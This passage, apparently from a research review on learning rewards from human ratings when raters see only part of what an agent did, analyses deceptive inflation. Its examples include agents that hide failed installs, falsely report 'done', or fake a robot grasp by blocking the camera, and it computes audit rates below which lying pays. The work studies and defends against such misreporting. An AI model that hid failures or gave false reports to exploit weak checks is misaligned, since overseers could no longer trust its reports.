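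The second step can fail if the adapted model represents what actually happened where it should represent the rater's mistaken belief. Suppose a faint shadow reveals the trick, and the model detects it but the rater doesn't. The rater believes a grasp occurred in both the real clip and the fake one, and values both at 10. The correct believed strengths, for overlap and grasp, are therefore (1, 1) for both clips, but the model gives (1, 1) for the real clip and (1, 0) for the fake. To reproduce the ratings, the learner has to give the overlap a reward of 10 and the grasp a reward of 0. It then values the trick at 10, as ordinary training does, so the belief model provides no benefit.

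Completeness is also a problem, because internal representations often contain thousands of numbers. If raters never suspect a certain kind of fault, no believed vector points in its direction and the ratings don't determine its reward. Learners normally handle this by preferring small weights, but the result then depends on how the model represents the task. Suppose the rater has seen only convincing grasps, rated 10, and clear misses, rated 0. If the features are "grasps the ball" and "only blocks the view", the smallest weights that fit are 10 and 0, so blocking the view gets a reward of 0. If the features are instead "overlap", which is present both when grasping the ball and when only blocking the view, and "grasps the ball", the weights are 5 and 5, so blocking the view gets 5. Both pairs of features contain the same information and fit the ratings equally well.

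### What is known about the assumptions

Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical. It includes no experiments with foundation models or human raters, and leaves testing the proposal to future work. *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning* (2026), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on this work, still describes it as theoretical conditions and an outline for practice. Other research, designed for other purposes, is relevant to individual steps of the proposal.

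For the first step, the model's representations have to capture what happened in the task, and good performance isn't enough to show that they do. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained foundation models on the orbits of planets and then adapted them to new physics tasks. The models predicted orbits well, but in the new tasks they consistently failed to apply Newtonian mechanics and behaved as if they relied on rules of thumb specific to each task. This result counts against assuming that a model has the right features just because it predicts well, though it doesn't rule out that a probe could find the relevant quantities in a larger model.

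The first step, covering, also requires less than it might seem to, because the learner only has to be able to read the feature from the representation, whether or not the model uses it. The forum post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026) raises the question of whether information that researchers can decode from a network's activity affects what the network does, but covering doesn't depend on the answer.

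The second step depends on how well models represent the beliefs of other people. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to language models of different sizes. Larger models and fine-tuned ones represented others' beliefs better, but the representations were sensitive to changes in the wording of the prompt. This is somewhat encouraging, since the proposal requires models to have some internal representation of what another person believes. But a character in a story who is wrong about where an object is differs a lot from a rater who misreads a software log. Lang and Forré's condition also requires the same translation to work for beliefs and for facts, so a probe that finds beliefs wouldn't meet it if its weights differed from those of the probe that finds facts.

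Raters' choices may also depend on beliefs that the third step leaves out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a preference model that includes what raters believe about the agent's capabilities. A rater might prefer an unfinished piece of work because they expect the agent to complete it well. If b̂(o) covers only what the agent has done so far, the learner will attribute this preference to the wrong features.

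The fourth step turns a representation into a target for training, and a small experiment suggests that this can go wrong even when a probe is very accurate. In a Stanford student project, *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters to solve Countdown puzzles, in which the solver must make a target number from a given set of numbers. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, a linear probe ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 98.2 per cent of the time, up from 91.2 per cent before. But when they added the same probe to the reward, performance collapsed. The models were small, and arithmetic correctness is far simpler than most of what raters care about. Even so, the spanning condition does not protect against this kind of failure, because it assumes that φ̂(s) stays accurate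 on every trajectory, including those that training finds because the probe overrates them.

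## How closely do real raters match the assumed rater?

The recovery results describe a rater who forms a belief about what happened, works out the return they expect, and chooses with a known kind of random error. Lang and colleagues accept that people don't really choose this way. They call the model optimistic and expect practice to be at least as bad. Each assumption supports a different part of the proofs:

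| The proofs assume that the rater | What fails without this |
|---|---|
| Has a stable belief about what lies behind each observation | The same report gets different values at different times, so no single belief matrix fits |
| Compares options by expected return | The learner recovers some other quantity, which may favour different behaviour |
| Makes random errors that follow a known rule | Choices give only an order, or the learner infers the wrong gaps |
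| Has one set of values | The learner recovers a mixture that may not match the raters' average |

The assumption about errors is more fragile than it looks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. Choices without errors show only the order of the outcomes, which is the same in both cases, so only the rater's errors can show whether the win is worth 11 or 9.

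With β = 1, a rater chooses the safe option over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. But people misclick. If a rater answered at random once in a hundred comparisons, a learner that ignored misclicks would infer a gap of about 5.3 between the two options in both cases.

### Raters with too little time

The best-known human study on this question, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 problems for each task, and hired 35 raters to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The raters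 had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

They trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one based on earlier human judgements of such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval did:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
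|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

To relate this to deceptive inflation, we can give a correct output a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, and treat the rater's verdict as the observed value. The error rate is then the average overestimate plus the average underestimate, and the approval rate minus the correctness rate is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. For programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount. If correctness did not change, nearly all the additional errors were approvals of wrong programs, which is deceptive inflation relative to the model before RLHF.

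The raters put at least as much effort into checking the programs written after RLHF as those written before it, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the programs written after RLHF were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the rater wrote.

The programming result needs careful interpretation because Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, rather than using ratings. They did this after a pilot study in which raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward predicted raters' verdicts nearly as well as one rater's verdicts predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but it built a known weakness of the raters into the training. For question answering, a general reward based on people's real preferences between chatbot responses led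 to a similar increase in approval of wrong answers, so the effect doesn't depend on using the simple-test reward. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the study didn't vary the raters' skill.

These raters had the passage and could run the code, so only the time limit restricted what they could check. The study therefore suggests that they did not adjust their beliefs about what lies behind a convincing output enough when training changed the model, though nobody told them which model had written each output.

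The study doesn't measure that belief. Raters stated their confidence on a five-step scale, but their pay encouraged them to exaggerate it. For a program, they earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence, $4 and $2 at 75 per cent confidence, and $2 for being unsure. A rater who thought the program equally likely to be right or wrong could therefore expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75 per cent and $2 from saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these answers as true probabilities. The raters also judged one output at a time, so the study doesn't test the rule for comparisons.

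### What raters miss in a full record

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. Giving them the whole record helps only if they notice what matters in it.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents. They ran tests and looked at the results, but didn't do the particular check that would have revealed a hidden bug. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading a step-by-step display missed small but consequential errors. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

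*AgentGUI* (2026) comes closer to measuring beliefs about particular events. Eight people answered 14 or 15 factual questions about each of two agent records, reading one in an ordinary dashboard and one in a new interface. They answered 80 per cent correctly with the dashboard and 93 per cent with the interface. Questions like these could be used to estimate the believed feature strengths in Lang and Forré's model. But the study compared two displays of a full record, so it doesn't show what people would have believed after reading only the agent's summary. It also scored answers as right or wrong, while the model uses the strength of people's beliefs.

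Language models that grade agents also miss failures. *AgentHorizon* (2026) gave model judges the screenshots and actions from long computer tasks. Of all the types of failure, the judges were worst at recognising harmful side effects. A judge could confirm that the requested output existed but overlook the action that made the work unacceptable.

A developer might assume that raters who receive the full record know everything in it, and so underestimate the penalty for side effects that raters sometimes miss. Suppose raters compare a clean piece of work with one that has a terrible side effect, which they notice half the time. They almost always choose the clean work when they notice the side effect and choose it half the time when they don't, so they choose it about 75 per cent of the time overall. With β = 1, the penalty inferred by assuming that they always notice is at most 1.1, however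 bad the side effect is. Even if raters missed it only a fifth of the time, the inferred penalty couldn't exceed 2.2.

### Outcomes or decisions?

The standard choice model assumes that people compare what happened, but they may instead judge how well the agent acted in the situation it faced. Knox and colleagues propose a model based on regret. The regret of an action is the value of the best available action minus the value of the one taken, and the regret of a sequence is the sum of its actions' regrets.

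Suppose every step on the way to a goal costs 1. One agent takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a return of −2 for these steps, so under the standard model raters will be indifferent between them. But the first agent has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

Knox and colleagues tested two models of how people choose between short stretches of driving, one based on summed reward and the other on regret. They taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game, asked them to compare stretches of driving from it, and kept 1,812 choices from 50 people who had understood the task. The summed reward model predicted these choices with a loss of 0.62 and the regret model with a loss of 0.57, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. With small sets of ratings, learning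 with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With large sets, both models did well.

The difference matters especially when raters compare fragments of a task. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which fragment has the higher total reward. But changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step would teach an agent to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting reward. The constant did no harm in the earlier proof because raters compared full trajectories and the learner added it once to each return.

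When raters compare complete tasks that start in the same state and involve no chance, judging by regret or by return leads to the same choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) has raters compare whole trajectories, partly to reduce the harm from a wrong model of how raters choose.

When outcomes depend on chance, a rater who judges by regret can change which policy training selects. In the CUDA example, with a success probability of 0.5 and an extra penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, installing CUDA with open logging is the best policy, so it has a regret of 0 even when the installation fails. Hiding errors has a regret of 0.5, and stopping after the drivers has a regret of 2.5. A log that mentions only the drivers therefore has an expected regret between 0.5 and 2.5, whatever the rater suspects. Because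 the rater always judges such a log to be worse than an admitted failure, the agent has no reason to hide bad luck, and ordinary training selects open logging.

The learner in this example still wrongly assumes that the rater compares returns, a kind of mistake that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines. With full observations, the mistake wouldn't change which complete policy comes out best, because the three regrets of 0, 0.5 and 2.5 are exactly how far the policies' true values of 3.5, 3 and 1 fall short of the best. So departures from the standard model don't always make things worse, although Lang and colleagues' description of the model as optimistic might suggest that they do.

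However, this rater has to know which decision was best, which requires knowing the odds that CUDA would install. Knox and colleagues note that raters without expertise are less likely to know this. Their human data also come from a game without chance, so the data don't show whether people mark down a good decision that turns out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and the question they are asked.

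Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether developers can get raters to match an assumed preference model more closely. They showed people the regret or summed reward of each option, trained them to use one of the two, or only changed the wording of the question. Each method moved people's choices towards the regret model, the summed-reward model or both. But when people were trained in one game and made their choices in another, only the training in summed reward carried over. The researchers suspect that learning to judge by regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. People trained to use summed reward followed it more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

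A developer therefore can't assume that the same choice rule fits raters whatever they are asked. Ratings given in response to "Did the agent act sensibly?" may need a different model from ratings given in response to "How well did this turn out?"

### Raters who differ in ways the learner can't see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but that the learner doesn't see, such as the rater's identity, their mood, or the instructions they followed. The paper proves that if the learner pools ratings affected by hidden context, standard training ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison.

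Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students, mostly from wealthy families, on college admissions. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of value from reading about a grant for poorer students and 20 per cent gain 10. The information is worth 1.2 points on average, but if each user picks what they prefer, it loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no learner can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

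The ranking is provably correct if hidden differences between raters add the same kind of independent random variation to every option. Ratings of final reports probably don't meet this condition, because raters who disagree about whether to trust an agent will value a report of "done" very differently but may agree about an admitted failure.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of values to each answer rather than a single value. In a well-known set of chatbot ratings, differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in value when raters judged helpfulness and 77 per cent when they judged harmlessness. When the learner pooled the two sets without knowing which question each rater had answered, the figure fell to 53 per cent. A second version of the method gave 63, 53 and 41 per cent for the same three cases. Both versions detected the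 pooling, but the estimated amount of hidden variation depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

We also can't tell from a wide range of values why raters disagree. Some may think the agent lied while others think it told the truth, or they may all suspect a lie and mind it to different degrees. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that the method also averages over hidden context for each answer separately, so it can't use the fact that several ratings came from the same person. The learner relied on that fact to compare the trusting and sceptical groups earlier.

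### Raters who change

Even a single rater may change during a task. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models this with a changing internal state, such as frustration or confidence that a text is making progress, that affects the reward. The paper shows that replacing this hidden state with its distribution given the visible history leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged. The reward then depends on the whole history, which fits Lang and Forré's broader definition of the return.

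Kausik and colleagues also show why learning from a single rating at the end can be slow. If a ten-digit lock clicks after every correct digit, an agent can find the combination in at most 100 tries. If it clicks only when the whole combination is right, the agent may have to search through ten billion possibilities. They prove that with feedback only at the end, the amount of trial and error needed grows exponentially with the number of digits for any algorithm. This limit on learning speed applies even when unlimited feedback would identify the reward. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how people's states change.

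The internal state in their model depends on events within one task. The belief matrix can represent a rater who grows suspicious halfway through a log, because it assigns a separate belief to every complete log. But a rater may also carry suspicion over from one task to the next, which the matrix cannot represent.

Suppose a CUDA rater normally thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a silent log hides a failure, but 70 per cent after recently catching the agent hiding one. Half the ratings are made at each level of suspicion. With the usual penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, the rater prefers the log that mentions only the drivers to an admitted failure 96 per cent of the time at the lower level and 69 per cent at the higher. A learner that pools these ratings and uses the correct average suspicion of 50 per cent infers a penalty of about 1.9, almost twice the true value. Because the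 sigmoid is curved, the estimate is wrong even though the average is right.

### Are a model grader's beliefs easier to measure?

Language models are in some ways easier to study as raters than people are. A developer can measure a fixed model's choice probabilities directly by asking it the same question thousands of times, without fatigue or memory of earlier logs affecting the answers. The developer can also show it only the report and ask how likely it is that the tests ran, then give the full record to a fresh copy. A person who has seen the record can't go back to judging the report without that knowledge.

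In *AgentHorizon*, one judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, received full records without the instructions the agents had been given. It classified 98.9 per cent of the records as successful, whether they matched the original instruction or the researchers had swapped them. The judge had no good basis for this without knowing the task, so it seems to assume success by default. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't bring to the user's attention and point to the evidence for them.

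But a model's stated probability may not be the one that drives its ratings, and it may change with the wording of the question. Bortoletto and colleagues found such sensitivity to wording in models' representations of other people's beliefs. Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity isn't reliable yet either. Wen and colleagues took a probe that could detect flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code and tried it on their own model after RLHF, where it did little better than guessing. They probed the model that wrote the code, so this is only indirect evidence about graders.

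A model grader's beliefs help a developer interpret human ratings only if the grader makes the same mistakes as the human raters, so a grader that notices more than they do would be unsuitable. If the grader's own ratings are the training data, its beliefs are the right ones to measure, but the recovered values are then the grader's. Lang and colleagues partly justify assuming a single set of values by pointing to raters who follow a written constitution or specification. For a model grader, the recovered values would reflect how it applies that document, including any misreading of it.

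## Does correcting for the raters' beliefs work in tests?

Suppose a developer has measured what raters believe and is willing to assume the standard choice model. Lang and colleagues describe a corrected training procedure for this case:

1. Guess a reward for every state.
2. Add up the guessed rewards along each trajectory to get its return.
3. For each observation, average these returns using the belief matrix B. This gives the return that a rater with the guessed rewards would expect.
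4. Put the expected returns into the choice model to predict how often the rater prefers one observation to another.
5. Compare the predictions with the rater's actual choices, adjust the guess to reduce the mismatch, and repeat from step 2.
6. When the fit stops improving, find the policy with the highest average return under the fitted rewards.

Ordinary training skips step 3 and predicts choices from the returns of the trajectories themselves. The corrected version needs explicit numbers for B and β, the sharpness of the rater's response.

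The mismatch for one comparison is −ln p, where p is the probability the learner gave to the choice the rater made. The mismatch is 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 0.69 if p is 0.5. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons covering every possible observation, the average mismatch is lowest for exactly the feedback-compatible rewards, those that would produce the feedback received. The true reward is one of these. If the ratings leave any ambiguity, other rewards fit equally well, and the one the learner ends up with depends on where the fitting started and how it proceeded.

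### Four small tests

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on their CUDA and NumPy examples. They kept the synthetic rater and the fitting method from their test of ordinary training, and used value iteration, a standard method for computing the best action in each state, to find the best policy for the fitted rewards. The table shows the policies that resulted, with their true values in brackets:

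| Setting | Best policy | Ordinary training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs half the time; rater 50% suspicious of a silent log | Log errors (3.5) | Hide errors (3) | Hide errors (3) |
| CUDA installs a tenth of the time; rater 90% suspicious | Stop after the drivers (1) | Log errors (−2.5) | Stop after the drivers (1) |
| NumPy installs half the time; rater 90% confident that a silent log means success | Default logging (3) | Stop after Python (1) | Default logging (3) |
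| NumPy installs half the time; rater 10% confident | Default logging (3) | Verbose logging (2.5) | Default logging (3) |

Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of the four settings, while the corrected version found it in three. Each result was the same in all ten training runs.

In the three settings where the correction helped, the rater values the corrected agent's logs less than the ordinary agent's (−4.4 against −2.5, 2.75 against 5.5, and 0.75 against 2.5). This is unavoidable, because ordinary training finds the policy whose logs the rater values most. A developer who compared the two agents by approval scores would conclude that the correction had made the agent worse.

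The NumPy settings illustrate the correction. If the log mentions only Python, either NumPy installed silently or the agent stopped after installing Python. The learner can calculate the return for stopping from three unambiguous logs. It takes the value of a log with Python and a NumPy error (0), subtracts the value of a log with only a NumPy error (−1), and adds the value of an empty log (0), which gives 1. A rater who is 90 per cent confident that NumPy installed silently values the ambiguous log at 5.5, so a silent installation must be worth (5.5 − 0.1 · 1)/0.9 = 6. A rater who is only 10 per cent confident values the same log at 1.5, which also gives (1.5 − 0.9 · 1)/0.1 = 6. The calculation relies on the return being a sum of state rewards, so that a NumPy error lowers it by the same amount with or without Python.

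Lang and colleagues didn't test what happens when the learner is wrong about the rater's beliefs, but their formulas show that the effect depends heavily on the setting. With the confident rater, the learner picks default logging as long as it assumes any confidence above zero. With the doubtful rater, a learner that assumed 20 per cent confidence instead of 10 would infer that a silent installation is worth only 3.5. It would value default logging at 1.75 and verbose logging at 2.5, so it would choose verbose logging, as ordinary training does. For the doubtful rater, the correction stops helping once the assumed confidence exceeds 12.5 per cent.

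No humans took part in the test, and the learner received the same belief matrix that generated the synthetic rater's choices. The results therefore show that, in tasks with seven states, the procedure can undo a distortion when given its exact form. They provide no evidence that anyone can measure real raters' beliefs well enough for the procedure to help.

### The failure and the lucky success

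The correction failed in the first CUDA setting because more than one set of rewards fits the ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the ratings determine only the average of the rewards for those two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose the rater thinks they are equally likely. The true reward for installing CUDA is 10 in both cases, but rewards of 11 with errors suppressed and 9 without fit the ratings just as well. Under these rewards, suppressing errors is worth 3.5 and logging them is worth 3, so the learner suppresses them. The ratings also don't determine how bad a hidden failure is.

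The second CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, yet the learner found the best policy. Lang and colleagues consider this luck. The learner also had more room for error, because the best policy leads the next best by 3.5 points instead of 0.5, and CUDA installs only a tenth of the time. If the rater again thought both kinds of success equally likely, the learner would attempt the installation only if the rewards for the two were at least as far apart as 45 and −25. Misjudging the hidden failure's reward could also change the policy, but only if the error were almost 4 points, compared with 2 in the first setting.

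The two NumPy successes didn't depend on luck, because those logs leave no ambiguity about the return.

### When the correction does harm

We saw earlier that a learner with the right beliefs can do worse than one that ignores them if two outcomes look alike and are equally good while a third is visibly better. Suppose an agent can choose between actions a, b and c. Actions a and b look alike and both have a true reward of 0, while c has a true reward of 1. Ordinary training recovers all three rewards, up to a constant, and picks c.

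The corrected learner allows a and b to have different rewards. If the rater thinks a and b are equally likely, rewards of 2, −2 and 1 fit the ratings as well as 0, 0 and 1. An agent trained on the first set picks a and gets 0 instead of 1. In general, if the rater assigns probability p to a, then for any number t the learner can add t(1 − p) to the reward of a and subtract tp from the reward of b without changing any rating.

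Ratings constrain an outcome's value least when raters think the outcome is unlikely, as with the trusted "done" message. If the rater is 90 per cent sure that the shared observation means a, the learner can raise b to 2 and still fit the ratings by lowering a to only about −0.2.

Lang and colleagues suggest looking for ways to choose among the rewards that fit the feedback, and for learners that act cautiously when the feedback doesn't determine which reward is right.

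### Choosing among rewards that fit

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has the same problem. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) write in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that there is generally no consensus on which reward a learner should pick when several explain someone's behaviour. Some methods choose the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than its alternatives by the widest margin. Others look for one that will carry over to new environments.

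Shehab and colleagues assume that the reward may change over time, but rarely, and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. It extends each stretch of behaviour for as long as a single reward can explain it, then starts a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest number of changes and that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They also propose looking for rewards built from as few features as possible, and use an approximation to find them.

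The proof is about finding the reward with the fewest changes, so the algorithm may return a wrong reward if the true one changes often. The method also starts from a policy in a fully visible environment, whereas a developer with ratings of final reports has much less information.

The "done" example shows what similar rules would do with such ratings. The true values are 10 for a success reported as "done" (a), −10 for a failure reported as "done" (b) and 0 for an admitted failure. Raters who see "done" think it is true with probability 0.8, so their ratings give the learner the equation 0.8a + 0.2b = 6. Suppose the learner is also given that every value lies between −10 and 10.

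| Rule for choosing | Inferred a and b | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 7.1 and 1.8 | Try to succeed, and report any failure as "done" |
| Fewest values other than zero | 7.5 and 0 | Try to succeed, with no reason to admit a failure |
| Best result in the worst compatible case | No single pair | Succeed 80 per cent of the time, otherwise fail and report "done" |

The first two rules select simple or moderate values, so they underestimate how much the rater dislikes false reports. The third rule, which maximises the worst case, gives the strangest result. Even if the agent could succeed every time, a learner using this rule would train it to fail on purpose in one task out of five and lie about it. An agent that always succeeded would really be worth 10, but the compatible values a = 5 and b = 10 put its worth at only 5. An agent whose "done" messages are true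 80 per cent of the time is worth 6 under every compatible pair, because its outcomes occur in exactly the proportions the rater expects.

The same rule works well in the three-action example. Action c beats the rater's average for the other two by 1 under every compatible reward, and no mixture of a and b can guarantee more than that average. Whether caution helps therefore depends on which possible rewards the learner includes. In the "done" example, assuming that a false report is never better than an admitted failure means that a must be at least 7.5, and always succeeding then has the best worst case. But the rule would still allow some false reports when success isn't always possible, because b might be exactly 0. To train the agent to admit every failure, a developer would have to assume that raters mind false reports.

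### When the learner's model of hidden events is wrong

The learner's own beliefs can be wrong too. In Zolnouri and Cayci's setting, the learner has to estimate the hidden states using a learned model of how states change and what observations they produce. An error in this model leads to wrong beliefs. The learner then computes the wrong features for the trajectories that raters compared, and so infers the wrong reward from their choices.

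Errors in the beliefs could build up over a long task, because each new belief starts from the previous one. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded on average if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures how little the next state depends on the current one. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current state at all, and 0 if some pair of current states can never lead to the same next state. κ_Φ similarly measures how much the observations from different states overlap. When α is below 1, the bound on the average belief error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the bound on the error from one step. In an example with four states, κ_P is 0.71 and κ_Φ is 0.32, so α is 0.88 and 1/(1 − α) is about 8.

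More informative observations make κ_Φ smaller and the condition harder to meet, because a striking observation leads to a large change in belief, which can magnify an existing error. The condition is also hard to meet in software. A deleted file stays deleted until something restores it, so if the agent does nothing, the states with and without the file remain distinct. κ_P is then 0, and α is at least 1 whatever the observations are. The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs in this case, but they might still be accurate because the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too conservative for nearly deterministic environments.

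The last step of the analysis bounds the error in the inferred reward. The part due to limited comparisons is proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The rest is roughly proportional to the square root of the belief error, so halving that part requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, unless the features are scaled down to compensate.

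Zolnouri and Cayci tested the steps separately on synthetic data. With 20 hidden states, belief errors rose at first and then levelled off, and were roughly proportional to the error in the model. In another test, a method for learning the model from 80,000 trajectories reduced the model's error to about 42 per cent of its starting value in 20 rounds. They ran this test on five environments they had selected for meeting conditions like those in their theorems.

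The reward test used belief errors set by hand, which misplaced between 5 and 30 per cent of the probability on average. It used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, with 100 repetitions of each setting. The reward error fell as the number of comparisons grew, and it was generally larger when the beliefs were less accurate. These results support the direction of the predicted effects, but no test covered every step from a learned model to an inferred reward.

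The measured reward errors also stayed below the theoretical bound, but this is weak evidence that the bound is correct. In this experiment, the limits on the features and rewards already keep the error below about 4, while the bound is about 8 even with the smallest belief error tested and unlimited comparisons.

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that ratings follow the correct beliefs given the observations and that only the learner's model is wrong, so improving the model brings the learner closer to the rater. Their work doesn't cover raters who are mistaken about what the agent did. With such raters, a better model of the environment can make the inferred values worse.

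The rater in the earlier running-time example valued "done after forty minutes" at 6 and "done after four seconds" at 0, after believing them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. Now suppose that several raters share these beliefs and values, and that the slower message is really true only 40 per cent of the time, while the raters are right about the faster one. A learner that knows the real frequencies but assumes that the raters know them too will solve

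0.4a + 0.6b = 6 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 0

It estimates the value of a success as −30 and that of a false report as 30, instead of 10 and −10. It would need the raters' mistaken figure of 0.8 to interpret the ratings correctly.

The last step of Zolnouri and Cayci's analysis doesn't depend on how the learner gets its beliefs, so it could also apply to a learner with a slightly wrong model of a mistaken rater's beliefs, as long as the ratings follow those beliefs and the other assumptions hold. But the bound measures the reward error mainly for differences that appear in the comparisons. If raters never suspect that the robot hand is only blocking the camera's view, the learner could be as wrong about the value of this trick as the limits on the rewards permit and still satisfy the bound.

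## How much extra observation would settle what ratings leave open?

The corrected training procedure reinterprets existing ratings, so it can't recover anything they leave undetermined. The alternative is to show raters something new. In the "done" example, a is the value of a success reported as "done", b is the value of a failure reported as "done", and an admitted failure is worth 0. The ratings gave one equation for the two unknowns, 0.8a + 0.2b = 6.

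### One audited report

Suppose the developer checks some "done" reports against the files, finds a false one, and asks raters to compare its full record with an admitted failure. The raters now know what they are comparing, so their choices give b directly. If b is −10, the earlier equation gives a = (6 + 2)/0.8 = 10, so auditing one kind of outcome settles both values.

Auditing a true "done" would also supply the missing equation, but less reliably. The developer would then calculate b = 30 − 4a, so an error of 1 in a would become an error of 4 in b. After auditing a false report, the developer calculates a = 7.5 − 0.25b, so an error of 1 in b becomes an error of only 0.25 in a. It is therefore better to audit the outcome that raters think is least likely.

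The developer doesn't need the exact value of b, which misclicks would make hard to measure. If b is negative, a is above 7.5, and the agent should try to succeed and admit any failure. A few dozen lopsided choices would establish that b is negative. The size of b matters only when the agent has to weigh a false report against something else, such as the effort of checking its own work.

The audit also makes mistakes about the raters' trust less harmful. With b fixed at −10, a learner who thinks raters believe "done" with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8 infers that a is 22, which is far too high but leads to the same behaviour. When the learner relied on sceptical raters instead of an audit, an error of 20 percentage points made a false report look better than an honest admission. If the developer audits true reports as well, the calculation no longer depends on the raters' trust.

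In the belief matrix, an audited outcome adds a row with a 1 for that outcome and 0 for every other. Each row removes at most one dimension of ambiguity, so if the ratings leave k dimensions undetermined, the developer needs at least k audited outcomes, and k well-chosen ones are enough. For "done", k is 1. For the earlier task with twenty yes-or-no facts, the developer could need over a million audits, but 21 are always enough if an outcome's value is the sum of the values of its facts.

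Finding the right outcomes to audit may be harder than auditing them. If a fifth of "done" reports are false, finding one at random takes five checks on average, but if only one in a thousand is false, it takes a thousand. The developer could instead stage a false report by adding "done" to a failed attempt. This takes almost no work, but it only covers failures the developer has thought of, and few people would have predicted a robot hand that hovers in front of the camera. Raters who have just seen a false report may also trust the next one less, which would change the 0.8 in the equation, so the developer should collect the ordinary ratings first or from different people.

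### Checking new tasks

Even after the developer knows that a is 10 and b is −10, the agent's "done" on each new task may be true or false. Training can score these reports correctly only if some record shows which are true. If the developer logs every command and file change, software may be able to apply the known values to the log without further ratings. Knowing the values doesn't help if the agent claims to have made a phone call that nobody recorded.

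*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The log is therefore worth half a point per task, even though the assistant already knows what the user wants.

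Training an honest agent can take many more checks than identifying the reward does. Suppose the developer checks a random fraction f of "done" reports, scores those at their true value, and scores the rest at 6, as raters do. An agent that has failed can expect 6(1 − f) − 10f = 6 − 16f from a false report and 0 from an admission. It gains by lying if the developer checks less than 37.5 per cent of "done" reports.

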